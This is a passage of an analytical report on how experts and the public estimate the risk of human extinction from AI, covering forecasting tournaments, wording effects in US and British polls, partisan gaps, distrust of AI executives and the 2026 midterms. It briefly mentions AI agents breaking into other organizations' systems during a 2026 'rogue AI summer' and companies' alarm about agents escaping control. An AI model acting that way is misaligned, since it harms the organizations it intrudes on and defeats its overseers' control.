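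Survival, meanwhile, tells us very little. Suppose one forecaster gives a 25% chance of extinction over the next 100 years and another gives 0.38%, and that both spread the risk evenly. The chance of getting through the first ten years is then about

0.75^(1/10) = 97.2% for the first, and 0.9962^(1/10) = 99.96% for the second.

Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely to be right would, after a decade in which nothing happened, be 50.7% confident in the second. If the danger arrives only with superintelligence, as most of the worried forecasters believe, uneventful years before then are even weaker evidence.

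Researchers can at least check predictions about nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and specialists did about equally well. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models scored much higher on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than either group had predicted, and the superforecasters underestimated the scores more than the specialists did.

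The superforecasters' record on AI progress was worse than the specialists', which weakens the case for trusting their 0.38% estimate, since their authority comes from their record. But this doesn't show that the specialists' 3% is closer to the truth. A person can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone, because extinction also depends on whether AI systems turn against people and whether people can stop them, neither of which the test scores measure.

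## Opinion polls: how many people think AI could end humanity

The share of people who appear worried that AI could end humanity depends largely on the question asked. In April 2023, YouGov (2023), a polling company, found that 46% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. That same month, Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked American adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, and 4% picked AI. Different questions also explain most of the spread in later figures, which go up to the 73% in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) who were concerned about a threat to human survival.

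The same person can raise one of these figures and lower another. A woman might think that humanity is most likely to end in a nuclear war, that AI might end it in a century or two, and that either would be horrifying. She will say that AI could threaten humanity's existence and that this concerns her. If the question has no deadline, she may call extinction from AI "somewhat likely." But she will call it unlikely within ten years, and she won't choose AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

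The highest figures come from questions that ask little more than whether AI could possibly end humanity. In August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to a YouGov poll reported in WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Questions about how likely this is are more demanding. YouGov asked one for Yahoo in October 2025, and Android Central reported the results. The lowest figures come from questions that have people weigh AI against other threats, either on a list or from memory. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that promotes public awareness of the danger, has asked Americans an unprompted question since 2022.

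| Question type | Wording (exact where quoted) | Pollster and date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | YouGov, via WIOD, August 2023 | US registered voters | 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said yes |
| Concern | Level of concern over "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | YouGov, April 3, 2023 | 20,810 US adults | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
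| Likelihood, no deadline | How likely AI is to end humanity | YouGov, April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Likelihood, no deadline | How likely AI is to destroy humanity one day | Yahoo/YouGov, via Android Central, October 23–27, 2025 | 1,770 US adults | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Likelihood, with a deadline | How likely AI is to cause human extinction within 10 years, and within 50 | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | 9% and 22% at least moderately likely |
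| Single most likely cause | One choice from a list of causes of extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | 4% chose AI |
| Most likely causes | Up to three from a list of those "most likely to cause human extinction" | YouGov, August 14–16, 2025 | 1,128 US adult citizens | 16% chose AI |
| Unprompted | Three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years" | Existential Risk Observatory, August 2026 | 300 US adults | 34% named AI |
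| Unprompted | Three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" | Rethink Priorities, July 31–August 2, 2024 | 1,452 British adults | 9% named AI |

### Concern mixes probability with dread

Rethink Priorities pointed out that when YouGov's respondents said how concerned they were about AI ending humanity, they might have been reporting how probable they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt, or some mixture. A commenter in the online discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* made much the same complaint. Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad, so almost anyone has a reason to say they are concerned.

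In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, people's concern about a possible cause of extinction did not always match how likely they thought it was. The poll asked about nine causes. An act of God was considered at least somewhat likely to end humanity by 62% of Americans, but only 42% were concerned about it, perhaps because some believers do not fear a divine ending. For AI the figures were close, with 44% considering it likely and 46% concerned. But AI ranked fifth of the nine by concern and seventh by likelihood, so it worried people more than its perceived likelihood alone would predict.

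People can also be concerned about a risk without worrying about it often. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects of any kind, on themselves or on society, and only 28% worried a fair amount or more. If the samples are comparable, at least 18% of Americans say they are concerned about AI ending humanity but don't worry much about AI from day to day. Both answers may well be honest, because being asked about extinction makes people think about it.

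Naming a cause has a similar effect. In its second poll, before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race ending, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. As in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, people gave higher answers to the narrower question, an inconsistency that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

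Critics of the first poll complained that just before asking about extinction, YouGov had asked about a proposed pause in AI development, in a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity." In the second poll, YouGov moved the pause question after the extinction question, listed AI with eight other threats, and asked about concern only if people had not already called extinction from AI impossible, as 10% did. Again 46% were concerned, so the earlier questions had not produced the result. But YouGov did not change the concern question itself, so the word "concerned" was still ambiguous.

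### A likely event with no date

Likelihood questions avoid this mixture of probability and dread, but without a deadline the answers are as hard to interpret as an undated p(doom). In the same YouGov poll, 18% of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end from any cause within ten years, and 51% thought so for the next thousand years. Rethink Priorities gave its question about AI a deadline for this reason, and got 9% for ten years and 22% for fifty, compared with 44% in YouGov's question without a deadline. The answer options may explain part of the difference, since "moderately likely" sounds like a slightly higher bar than "somewhat likely." But the deadline must still matter a lot, because the share more than doubled between ten years and fifty with the same options.

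The Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025 had no such deadline, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Android Central also reported that 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. The two shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents called both outcomes likely. Both could be true, because people could use an AI of limited intelligence to do something catastrophic. But most accounts of extinction from AI begin with systems smarter than people, so many respondents evidently had something else in mind or were agreeing with whatever sounded plausible.

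Seven months later, the magazine The Argument polled registered voters, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, about half the earlier figure (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The two polls differed in wording and sample, so the gap doesn't show that fear fell sharply between autumn and spring.

People may also hold back answers that they think will make them look foolish. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess how many other Americans considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, both above the 9% who gave that answer themselves. The gap might mean that people slightly underreport their own fears, but Rethink Priorities acknowledged that it might equally mean they are bad at guessing what strangers think.

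### Percentages, odds and middle options

Asking for a number instead of a word makes things worse. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament of superforecasters and specialists, also surveyed college graduates, mostly American and British, on some of the same questions. The institute found that the form of the answer could swamp everything else. When members of the public gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X," with the odds of events such as being struck by lightning as examples, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first answer is higher by a factor of

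0.05 ÷ (1/15,000,000) = 750,000.

The question covered extinction from every cause, so it doesn't measure fear of AI. The results do show how little a single number from a non-specialist can reveal. Many people who answer in percentages use only whole numbers, so their lowest answer above zero is one in a hundred. The odds format makes tiny chances easy to express, and the lightning example may also have suggested that the researchers wanted tiny chances. Since the format and the examples changed together, it is hard to know which had the larger effect. Neither median is likely to be what the public really believes, because few people have ever formed a precise enough belief on this subject to give the same answer to both versions of the question.

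Rethink Priorities had the same difficulty when it asked Americans for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. The median is also three times the 5% that the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents gave for extinction from all causes. The two surveys reached different people at different times, but extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from all causes, so the gap is another sign that the public's percentages are rough.

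The choice of verbal answers also matters, though much less. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a comparison of five surveys, reports that 37% of Americans chose the middle answer when the Pew Research Center asked whether AI made them more excited or more concerned. YouGov's extinction question has no neutral answer. People can say they are very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or unsure. If there had been a midpoint, some of the "somewhat" group would probably have chosen it. That group made up 27 of the 46 points in April 2023.

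Wording sometimes has little effect. YouGov randomly assigned respondents in its second poll to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% for the bare question, 61% when it cited the worried technology leaders, and 60% when it also cited their critics. People may have firmer views about a concrete proposal than about the probability of an event that has never happened. For extinction, it is safest to compare answers to exactly the same question at different times.

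### YouGov's concern question since 2023

YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about AI ending the human race since April 2023, when 46% were at least somewhat concerned, including 19% who were very concerned. The total fell to 43% in a November 20 poll of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023), then to 39% in a 2024 poll cited by New Humanist. It was 36% in a poll of 1,110 people conducted from November 27 to December 3, 2024 (MarketingProfs).

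Chance alone could hardly have produced the ten-point decline. The first poll had more than 20,000 respondents and a margin of error below one percentage point, and the margin for a sample of 1,110 is three or four points. The reasons for the decline are less clear. The first polls came during the excitement over ChatGPT and an open letter calling for a pause, and by late 2024 neither was still news.

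The evidence that growing familiarity with AI explains the fall in concern is weak. The share of Americans who had ever used AI tools did rise from 51% in March 2024 to 59% in December, according to YouGov, while concern fell. But in April 2023, 63% of people who used AI at least somewhat often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used it. And in December 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. If using AI or knowing about it reassured people, these groups should have been less concerned than others. Age probably explains some of the difference, since young people use AI more. In the 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, twice the share among people aged 65 and over, although the two groups were equally likely to be concerned about nuclear weapons.

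Concern stayed low into the spring. YouGov found 37% in March 2025, including 14% who were very concerned. It then rose to 43% by June 27–30, when YouGov (2025) polled 1,112 adult citizens with a margin of error of about four points. If the March poll was as precise, the margin on the difference between them is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points,

so the six-point rise only just exceeds what chance might produce. Other answers moved in the same direction, which makes it more believable. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. This also suggests that extinction was not the main thing on people's minds. As they soured on AI in general, they became more willing to say that its worst imaginable outcome concerned them.

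In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put concern at 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. If moderates fall between the two, overall concern was higher than the 43% of the previous summer and very likely higher than the 46% of 2023. Overall concern would reach 46% if about one person in eight answered as liberals do and everyone else answered as conservatives do, and liberals make up more than an eighth of the country.

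### A gap between liberals and conservatives

In 2023, YouGov found that liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about human extinction from AI, at 42% and 45%. Three years later, concern had risen by 19 points among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, so the issue had become politically polarized.

The gap seems to be recent, and most of it probably opened after the summer of 2025. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that in August 2025, 34% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans felt negative about AI, so Republicans were, if anything, more hostile. In both parties, 36% thought AI's drawbacks for society outweighed its benefits. YouGov reported that in a survey of early 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising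 quickly* (2026) found that by September 18–21, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. The dating is rough because these are different questions and not all Democrats are liberals.

One possible cause is who has been giving the warnings. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an earlier round of research that tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, and conservatives did not. The research predates the Anthropic resignation of September 2026, so the resignation cannot have created the difference. The finding gives some reason to doubt that the chief executives' testimony will persuade the whole country.

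Party politics is another possible explanation. In October 2025 the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI began publicly accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering, which gave Republicans who trust the White House a reason to see warnings of extinction as an opponent's cause. Liberals may have had a reason to see them as their own side's cause. The timing fits, but the polls can't distinguish this from a simpler possibility, that liberals have come to dislike AI and its owners generally and express that dislike when asked how concerned they are. Polls that asked over several years how likely extinction is, and broke down the answers by ideology, would help. If liberals had become more afraid of extinction itself, they should also think it more likely, whereas dislike alone would mostly raise their stated concern.

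The party difference is reversed when polls ask about the most likely *cause* of extinction. In the August 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats included AI among their three choices. Rethink Priorities had found a similar pattern in 2023, when 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI as the single most likely cause. Republicans did not necessarily fear AI more. In 2025, 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Republicans with more choices for other causes. Rethink Priorities suspected the same effect in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI and among the less likely to name climate change.

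Americans as a whole ranked AI fifth on the August 2025 list of threats, at 16%, about level with volcanoes and tsunamis. Nuclear war came first at 55%, followed by climate change at 34%, a pandemic at 26% and an asteroid at 22%, while 3% chose a zombie apocalypse. The two-to-one age difference appeared here too, with 21% of adults under 30 and 11% of those 65 and over choosing AI. Two months later, more than half of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity. The two results are compatible, because a person can think AI is likely to destroy humanity and still consider three other threats likelier.

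### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to write down three events that might cause human extinction within a century, in order of probability. It does not give them a list to choose from, because a list reminds people of threats they had not been thinking about. Respondents count as aware of the risk from AI if any of their answers mentions AI, robots or computers, but "technology" alone is not enough. The share who were aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

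About 300 people took part in each wave. The 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a sample of *n* people is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which for the latest wave is 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300), or about 5.4 points. For the first wave it is 2.9 points. The rise from 7% to 34% is therefore far beyond chance. The steps along the way are less certain. The margin on the difference between two waves comes from adding their squared margins and taking the square root. The rise from 12% to 15% was well within it. The most recent rise, of ten points, has a margin of about 7.2, so it was probably real but might have been as small as three points or as large as 17.

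The Observatory suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now growing faster than in the previous two years. The share rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month between December and August. The difference of 0.8 points has a margin of error of about 1.1, so steady growth since 2024 would fit the data nearly as well. The Observatory also thinks that faster progress in AI and the widely reported "rogue AI summer" of 2026 may have raised awareness. That is plausible, but five surveys cannot establish a cause. The resignation at Anthropic cannot explain the rise, because it came after the August survey.

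These margins cover only random sampling error. The Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and limits its sample to adults who live in the US and speak fluent English. People who earn money online may see more of AI, and more surveys about AI, than other Americans do. If that difference has grown since 2022, some of the rise reflects changes on Prolific rather than in the country. The Observatory says that some participants did not take all the questions seriously and that the 34% alone is not very meaningful. The series supports the conclusion that far more people of this kind now connect AI with extinction unprompted than did four years ago. It doesn't show that a third of Americans expect AI to kill everyone, since respondents only had to list events that *could* do so.

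The 34% is also not directly comparable with YouGov's 16% because the Observatory asks everyone for three causes, while YouGov's respondents could choose up to three and chose about two on average. If they had all chosen three, in the same proportions, about 23% would have picked AI, which is close to the 24% the Observatory found four months later.

British evidence shows more clearly how much difference a prompt makes. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities put an open question much like the Observatory's to 1,452 British adults, also on Prolific, but weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, vote and other characteristics. An AI model sorted the answers, and the researchers checked the sorting by hand. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%, while about 9% named AI.

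When YouGov offered Britons a list of threats in 2023, 17% chose AI. Fewer named it in response to the open question, although most other threats came up more often there, probably because people asked to write down three things usually did so. Climate change, for instance, was at 38% on YouGov's list and 58% in the open answers. Rethink Priorities offers two explanations for the difference with AI: people may find extinction from AI plausible only when someone brings it up, or they may think of it but fear looking silly, in which case seeing AI on a list may reassure them that a pollster considers it a respectable answer. If the first explanation is right, the open question measures awareness well; if the second is right, it misses people who are already worried.

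### Outside the United States

The difference between Britain and the US looks small when pollsters ask similar questions. New Humanist reports that the share of Britons who included AI among the three most likely causes of extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023. The American figure in 2025 was 16%. The larger gap between the 9% of Britons who named AI unprompted in 2024 and the 34% of Americans who did so in 2026 may not be due to country alone, because the surveys were also two years apart and weighted differently. The Observatory's American figure for April 2024 was 15%.

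Rethink Priorities cites an early Observatory survey in which 11% of Dutch respondents named AI unprompted, compared with 7% of US respondents. Each country's sample was only about 300 people, so the four-point difference could easily be chance. At most, the survey suggests that people outside the US also had the idea that AI could end humanity before the chief executives signed the extinction statement.

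Polls that cover many countries usually ask whether AI will do good or harm, which is a much broader question than whether it could end humanity. In September 2026, Gallup reported a "Paradox of the Worried West", in which wealthy countries where many people use AI daily tended to be more fearful about the future with it (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Fear of extinction may follow the same pattern, but people can expect AI to make the world worse by taking jobs or spreading lies without thinking of extinction at all. The two kinds of question also drew different answers from Americans who use AI often. Frequent users were more concerned than others about extinction in 2023, but in June 2025 about half of weekly users expected AI to be good for society, nearly twice the share who expected it to be bad.

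## Opinion polls: how much weight people give the risk

Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not rank AI among their top issues. The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reported that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

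Subtracting that 25% from the 27% leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two. The other 4% who put it there did not think extinction likely. The share who gave AI priority was therefore

2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7% among voters who thought extinction likely, and 4 ÷ 73 ≈ 5% among everyone else.

Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could be anything from about 4% to 11%. Even at the top of that range, roughly nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction put two other issues first. Most of the voters who gave AI priority probably had some other reason for it.

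Some voters may think extinction is likely but a century away, or may rank AI third among issues. These reasons could explain part of the result, but they seem unlikely to account for 25% of the electorate.

### Why belief might not become a priority

The answers may be shallow. Someone who has never thought about extinction can quickly call it likely because that answer fits a general dislike of AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults and was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI. It asked whether various risks were good or bad reasons not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason, which hints at shallow answers. Some of them may have meant that they didn't believe the prediction, but others were probably confused by the scale, on which "good"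 meant a good reason to stop.

A pollster could test for shallow answers by asking the same people the same question a month later. If many people who first said "likely" then said "unlikely," the original 27% would mean little. If nearly everyone gave the same answer, their low ranking of AI would need another explanation.

One possible explanation is that people may fully believe the danger is real but see no point in making a political priority of something they can't influence. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, brought up the film *Terminator* when the Associated Press interviewed him about AI, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which quotes him, reports that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, which leaves voters in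 that group with nobody to vote for on the issue. Bryson Gillette also found that 67% expected superhuman AI to be developed, while only 23% thought something would prevent it.

If helplessness is the cause, people who expect extinction but think the government could prevent it should rank AI much higher than those who think the outcome is fixed. A poll could test this by adding one question.

The Argument's staff favor a third explanation, that the concern is real but dormant until something triggers it. Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. He compares it to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States. Polls showed that ending it would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly Republicans would suffer until it happened in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that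 for AI the trigger will be a crisis. Their poll offers some support for this explanation. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

The comparison with abortion is limited because extinction would leave no voters to react. The trigger would have to be a smaller disaster, or a near miss that people recognized as one. To detect its effect, researchers would need to interview the same voters before and after the event and check whether those who had expected extinction raised AI among their priorities more than others did. The summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, was a possible trigger, but views of AI's effect on daily life changed little. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives,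 compared with 53% in September.

All three explanations may be right about different people. Each would produce the same survey answers, so the 27% is a poor guide to how voters would behave if a politician asked them to give something up for safety.

### Quinnipiac's poll of September 2026

Quinnipiac published its second AI poll of the year on September 30, after the warnings from Anthropic's staff. The poll covered survival, trust and regulation together, so it shows more about what people want done than most polls do.

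| What Quinnipiac University asked | Answers |
|---|---|
| Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all concerned |
| The greater concern | 52% people using AI to harm humanity, 33% autonomous AI agents harming humanity, 2% no harm, 12% no opinion |
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
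| Importance of guardrails for AI in the US | 74% very, 17% somewhat, 3% not so, 4% not at all important |
| Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| What US companies should do about the pace of development | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down, the rest another answer or no opinion |
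| Effect of AI on day-to-day life | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm, 13% no opinion |

A vaguer question about AI drew similar levels of concern. In March, 80% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI in general, and 38% were very concerned. Six months later, 73% were concerned about human survival, and again 38% were very concerned. Many respondents may have been expressing the same general unease both times.

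Respondents were more worried about people misusing AI than about AI agents acting on their own, by 52% to 33%. Much of the companies' alarm in 2026, however, was about agents escaping control. This difference affects policy, because strict control over who can use AI might satisfy a person who fears its use by terrorists or dictators but would do nothing about a system that escapes its own developer. The poll question was about harm to humanity, which could be far milder than extinction.

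Other pollsters also find that Americans want AI to develop more slowly. Ortutay and Sanders report on a late September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About three quarters of Democrats said too fast, and about half of Republicans did. In December 2025, eight in ten voters had already preferred careful development to racing countries such as China, according to Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*.

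Support for a complete halt depends on the alternatives a poll offers. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% of likely voters supported pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence, while 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. The polling firm, Data for Progress, asked over 1,300 people about Senator Bernie Sanders's bill and released the results the day after the resignation at Anthropic, so most respondents had probably not heard about the resignation when they answered. When Quinnipiac offered four choices later that month, only 30% wanted development to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Much of the apparent support for a pause thus comes from people who want some action and would choose a milder measure if offered one.

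Support for safety standards seems firmer. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development as a drawback in its question, and 86% accepted it. In a June 2026 survey for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered. The institute campaigns for such rules, but Quinnipiac doesn't, and its result was just as lopsided. Still, few people can picture what they would lose from slower development. Neither poll included a question about whether voters would accept a later cancer treatment or a smaller pension fund in return for safer AI.

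### What distrust of company leaders implies

Nearly three quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, and 45% have none. Trust in businesses that use AI is also low. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted them at least somewhat to use it responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

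Many Americans distrust the executives who warn of the danger but still take it at least somewhat seriously. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% distrusted the companies' leaders, so at least 47% of Americans (73 + 74 − 100) belonged to both groups.

Distrust can even make a warning more persuasive, depending on what people think a greedy company would do. Suppose two people distrust AI executives equally, and each starts by giving a catastrophe a 10% chance. The first thinks that companies hide dangers that might hurt sales. She would expect a public warning 30% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it weren't. The second thinks that fear sells, and would expect a warning 80% of the time either way. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after a warning are

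(odds before) × P(warning, if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning, if it isn't).

The first person's odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, or a 40% chance, while the second person's chance stays at 10%. Both would tell Quinnipiac they had no trust in AI executives.

None of these polls asked people how they interpret company leaders' warnings of extinction. A useful poll would mention the warnings, then ask separately whether respondents think the leaders believe them, whether they are true, and whether the leaders are making them for money, since a person could answer yes to all three. Bryson Gillette came closest by asking whom people trust for guidance on AI safety. University researchers, international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists were among the most trusted, and one person in five trusted nobody. Unlike other respondents, adults who knew little about what AI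 can do trusted company executives and engineers about as much as nonprofit researchers.

Low trust in AI executives is a problem for Anthropic's argument that a careful company should be at the frontier, because people who don't trust the executives have little reason to believe that any company is the careful one. They have more reason to want outsiders to check the companies, which would explain why independent standards are so popular among people who agree on little else about AI. But Balara found little agreement on who should regulate AI, and Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

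### Extinction beside jobs, children and electricity bills

General attitudes to AI had been negative for years before the warnings of September 2026, and extinction was only one of many possible reasons. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 38% in 2022 but the same as in 2023. In Gallup's polling, 39% thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as the 40% in 2023.

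When people rate reasons for opposing AI one at a time, they rate nearly all of them alike. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 66% called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI. The figures were similar for loss of control (66%), the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology (65%), and changes to human society and values (61%). When asked about expert-level AI, which would match skilled people instead of surpassing them, 61% called mass unemployment a good reason not to build it. Extinction scored only five points higher than mass unemployment, which is odd given how much worse it would be. People can endorse every worry when they rate each one separately, so we learn little from their ratings about which worries they would act on.

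Americans also gave two concerns about equal weight when AP-NORC asked what the government should do. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, which is the reason companies and the White House most often give for moving fast.

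Job losses are the more widely expected harm. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. Yet only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. This resembles the gap between expecting extinction and ranking AI as a priority, since in both cases people predict serious harm but don't treat it as their own problem. Workers can reasonably expect job losses without worrying about their own jobs, because most may keep theirs. Extinction would spare nobody, so the same lack of personal concern is harder to justify and more likely to reflect an answer given without much thought.

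Polls on children mostly cover narrower matters. In March, 64% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% in April 2025. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants tighter regulation, reported in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) that 81% of likely voters thought Congress should not block state laws protecting children's safety and privacy online. These results show that child safety is popular, but not whether it troubles people more than extinction does, because neither poll had people choose between the two.

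Electricity bills have the clearest link to what people oppose. Quinnipiac found in March that 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their community, while 24% supported it. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. So about 47% of all adults (72% of 65%) opposed a local data center at least partly because of electricity costs. But Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so people who opposed a data center out of fear of AI couldn't say so.

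Other evidence suggests that some opponents had such motives. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that people in focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan called data centers "soulless," and that some wondered whether the centers would expand surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought that broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw the buildings, and Mills notes that executives' public warnings about jobs and other risks had reinforced those anxieties. If so, some of the fear the companies stirred up was directed at their own data centers. People who feel helpless about AI in general would also have good reason to oppose data centers, because a town can block one but can't stop the development of superintelligence.

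### Continued use and the midterm elections

Americans have been using AI more even as they worry about it more. Quinnipiac polls found that the share who had used it to research a subject rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who volunteered that they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points.

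Continued use of chatbots is weak evidence that people don't mean what they say about the risk, although a boycott would show that they were serious. One person who gives up a chatbot loses its help and reduces the risk of extinction by practically nothing. Similarly, a person can fly on vacation while sincerely wanting governments to limit carbon emissions. The warnings are also about future systems, so someone may consider today's models safe and still expect later ones to be deadly.

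Voting is much easier than giving up a useful tool, so the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, were a better test. They came less than two months after extinction made the front pages, and both parties' candidates talked about AI. Even so, in the week before the election, voters put the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran first, according to Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters chose the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy.

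How much AI seemed to matter to voters depended on the question. In Buchanan's polling after the election, AI ranked last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1%. In an October NBC News poll, 3% considered AI data centers the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). But in NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026). The exit poll asked about AI and data centers by name and let voters choose as many factors as they liked, whereas the other two polls asked what mattered most. A voter angry about their electricity bill could have chosen the cost of living in October and still called data centers a major factor on election day.

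Reason cites the 56% to argue that data centers were an important issue after all, though it concedes that Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that the issue no longer set Democrats apart because candidates of both parties had turned against data centers. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, is more cautious, judging that AI did not seem to decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits the Democrats' victories to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

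Individual race results can't settle this, because the Democrats won almost everywhere. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published had records favoring rapid adoption of AI. That means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. Gage counts 11 candidates targeted by two groups that oppose the AI industry. All 11 lost, but some would have lost anyway in a landslide.

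The local ballot measures are much better evidence because each put a single subject to voters. The side opposed to data centers won 40 of 41. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed construction and rejected 13 that would have supported it, and Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. The subject had hardly figured in politics a year earlier, so voters can act quickly on a dislike of AI once it has a local target and costs them money. This fits the idea that people who are already concerned act when something triggers them, though the trigger here was probably the cost of electricity. No measure was about extinction, and the results don't show how many voters had it in mind.

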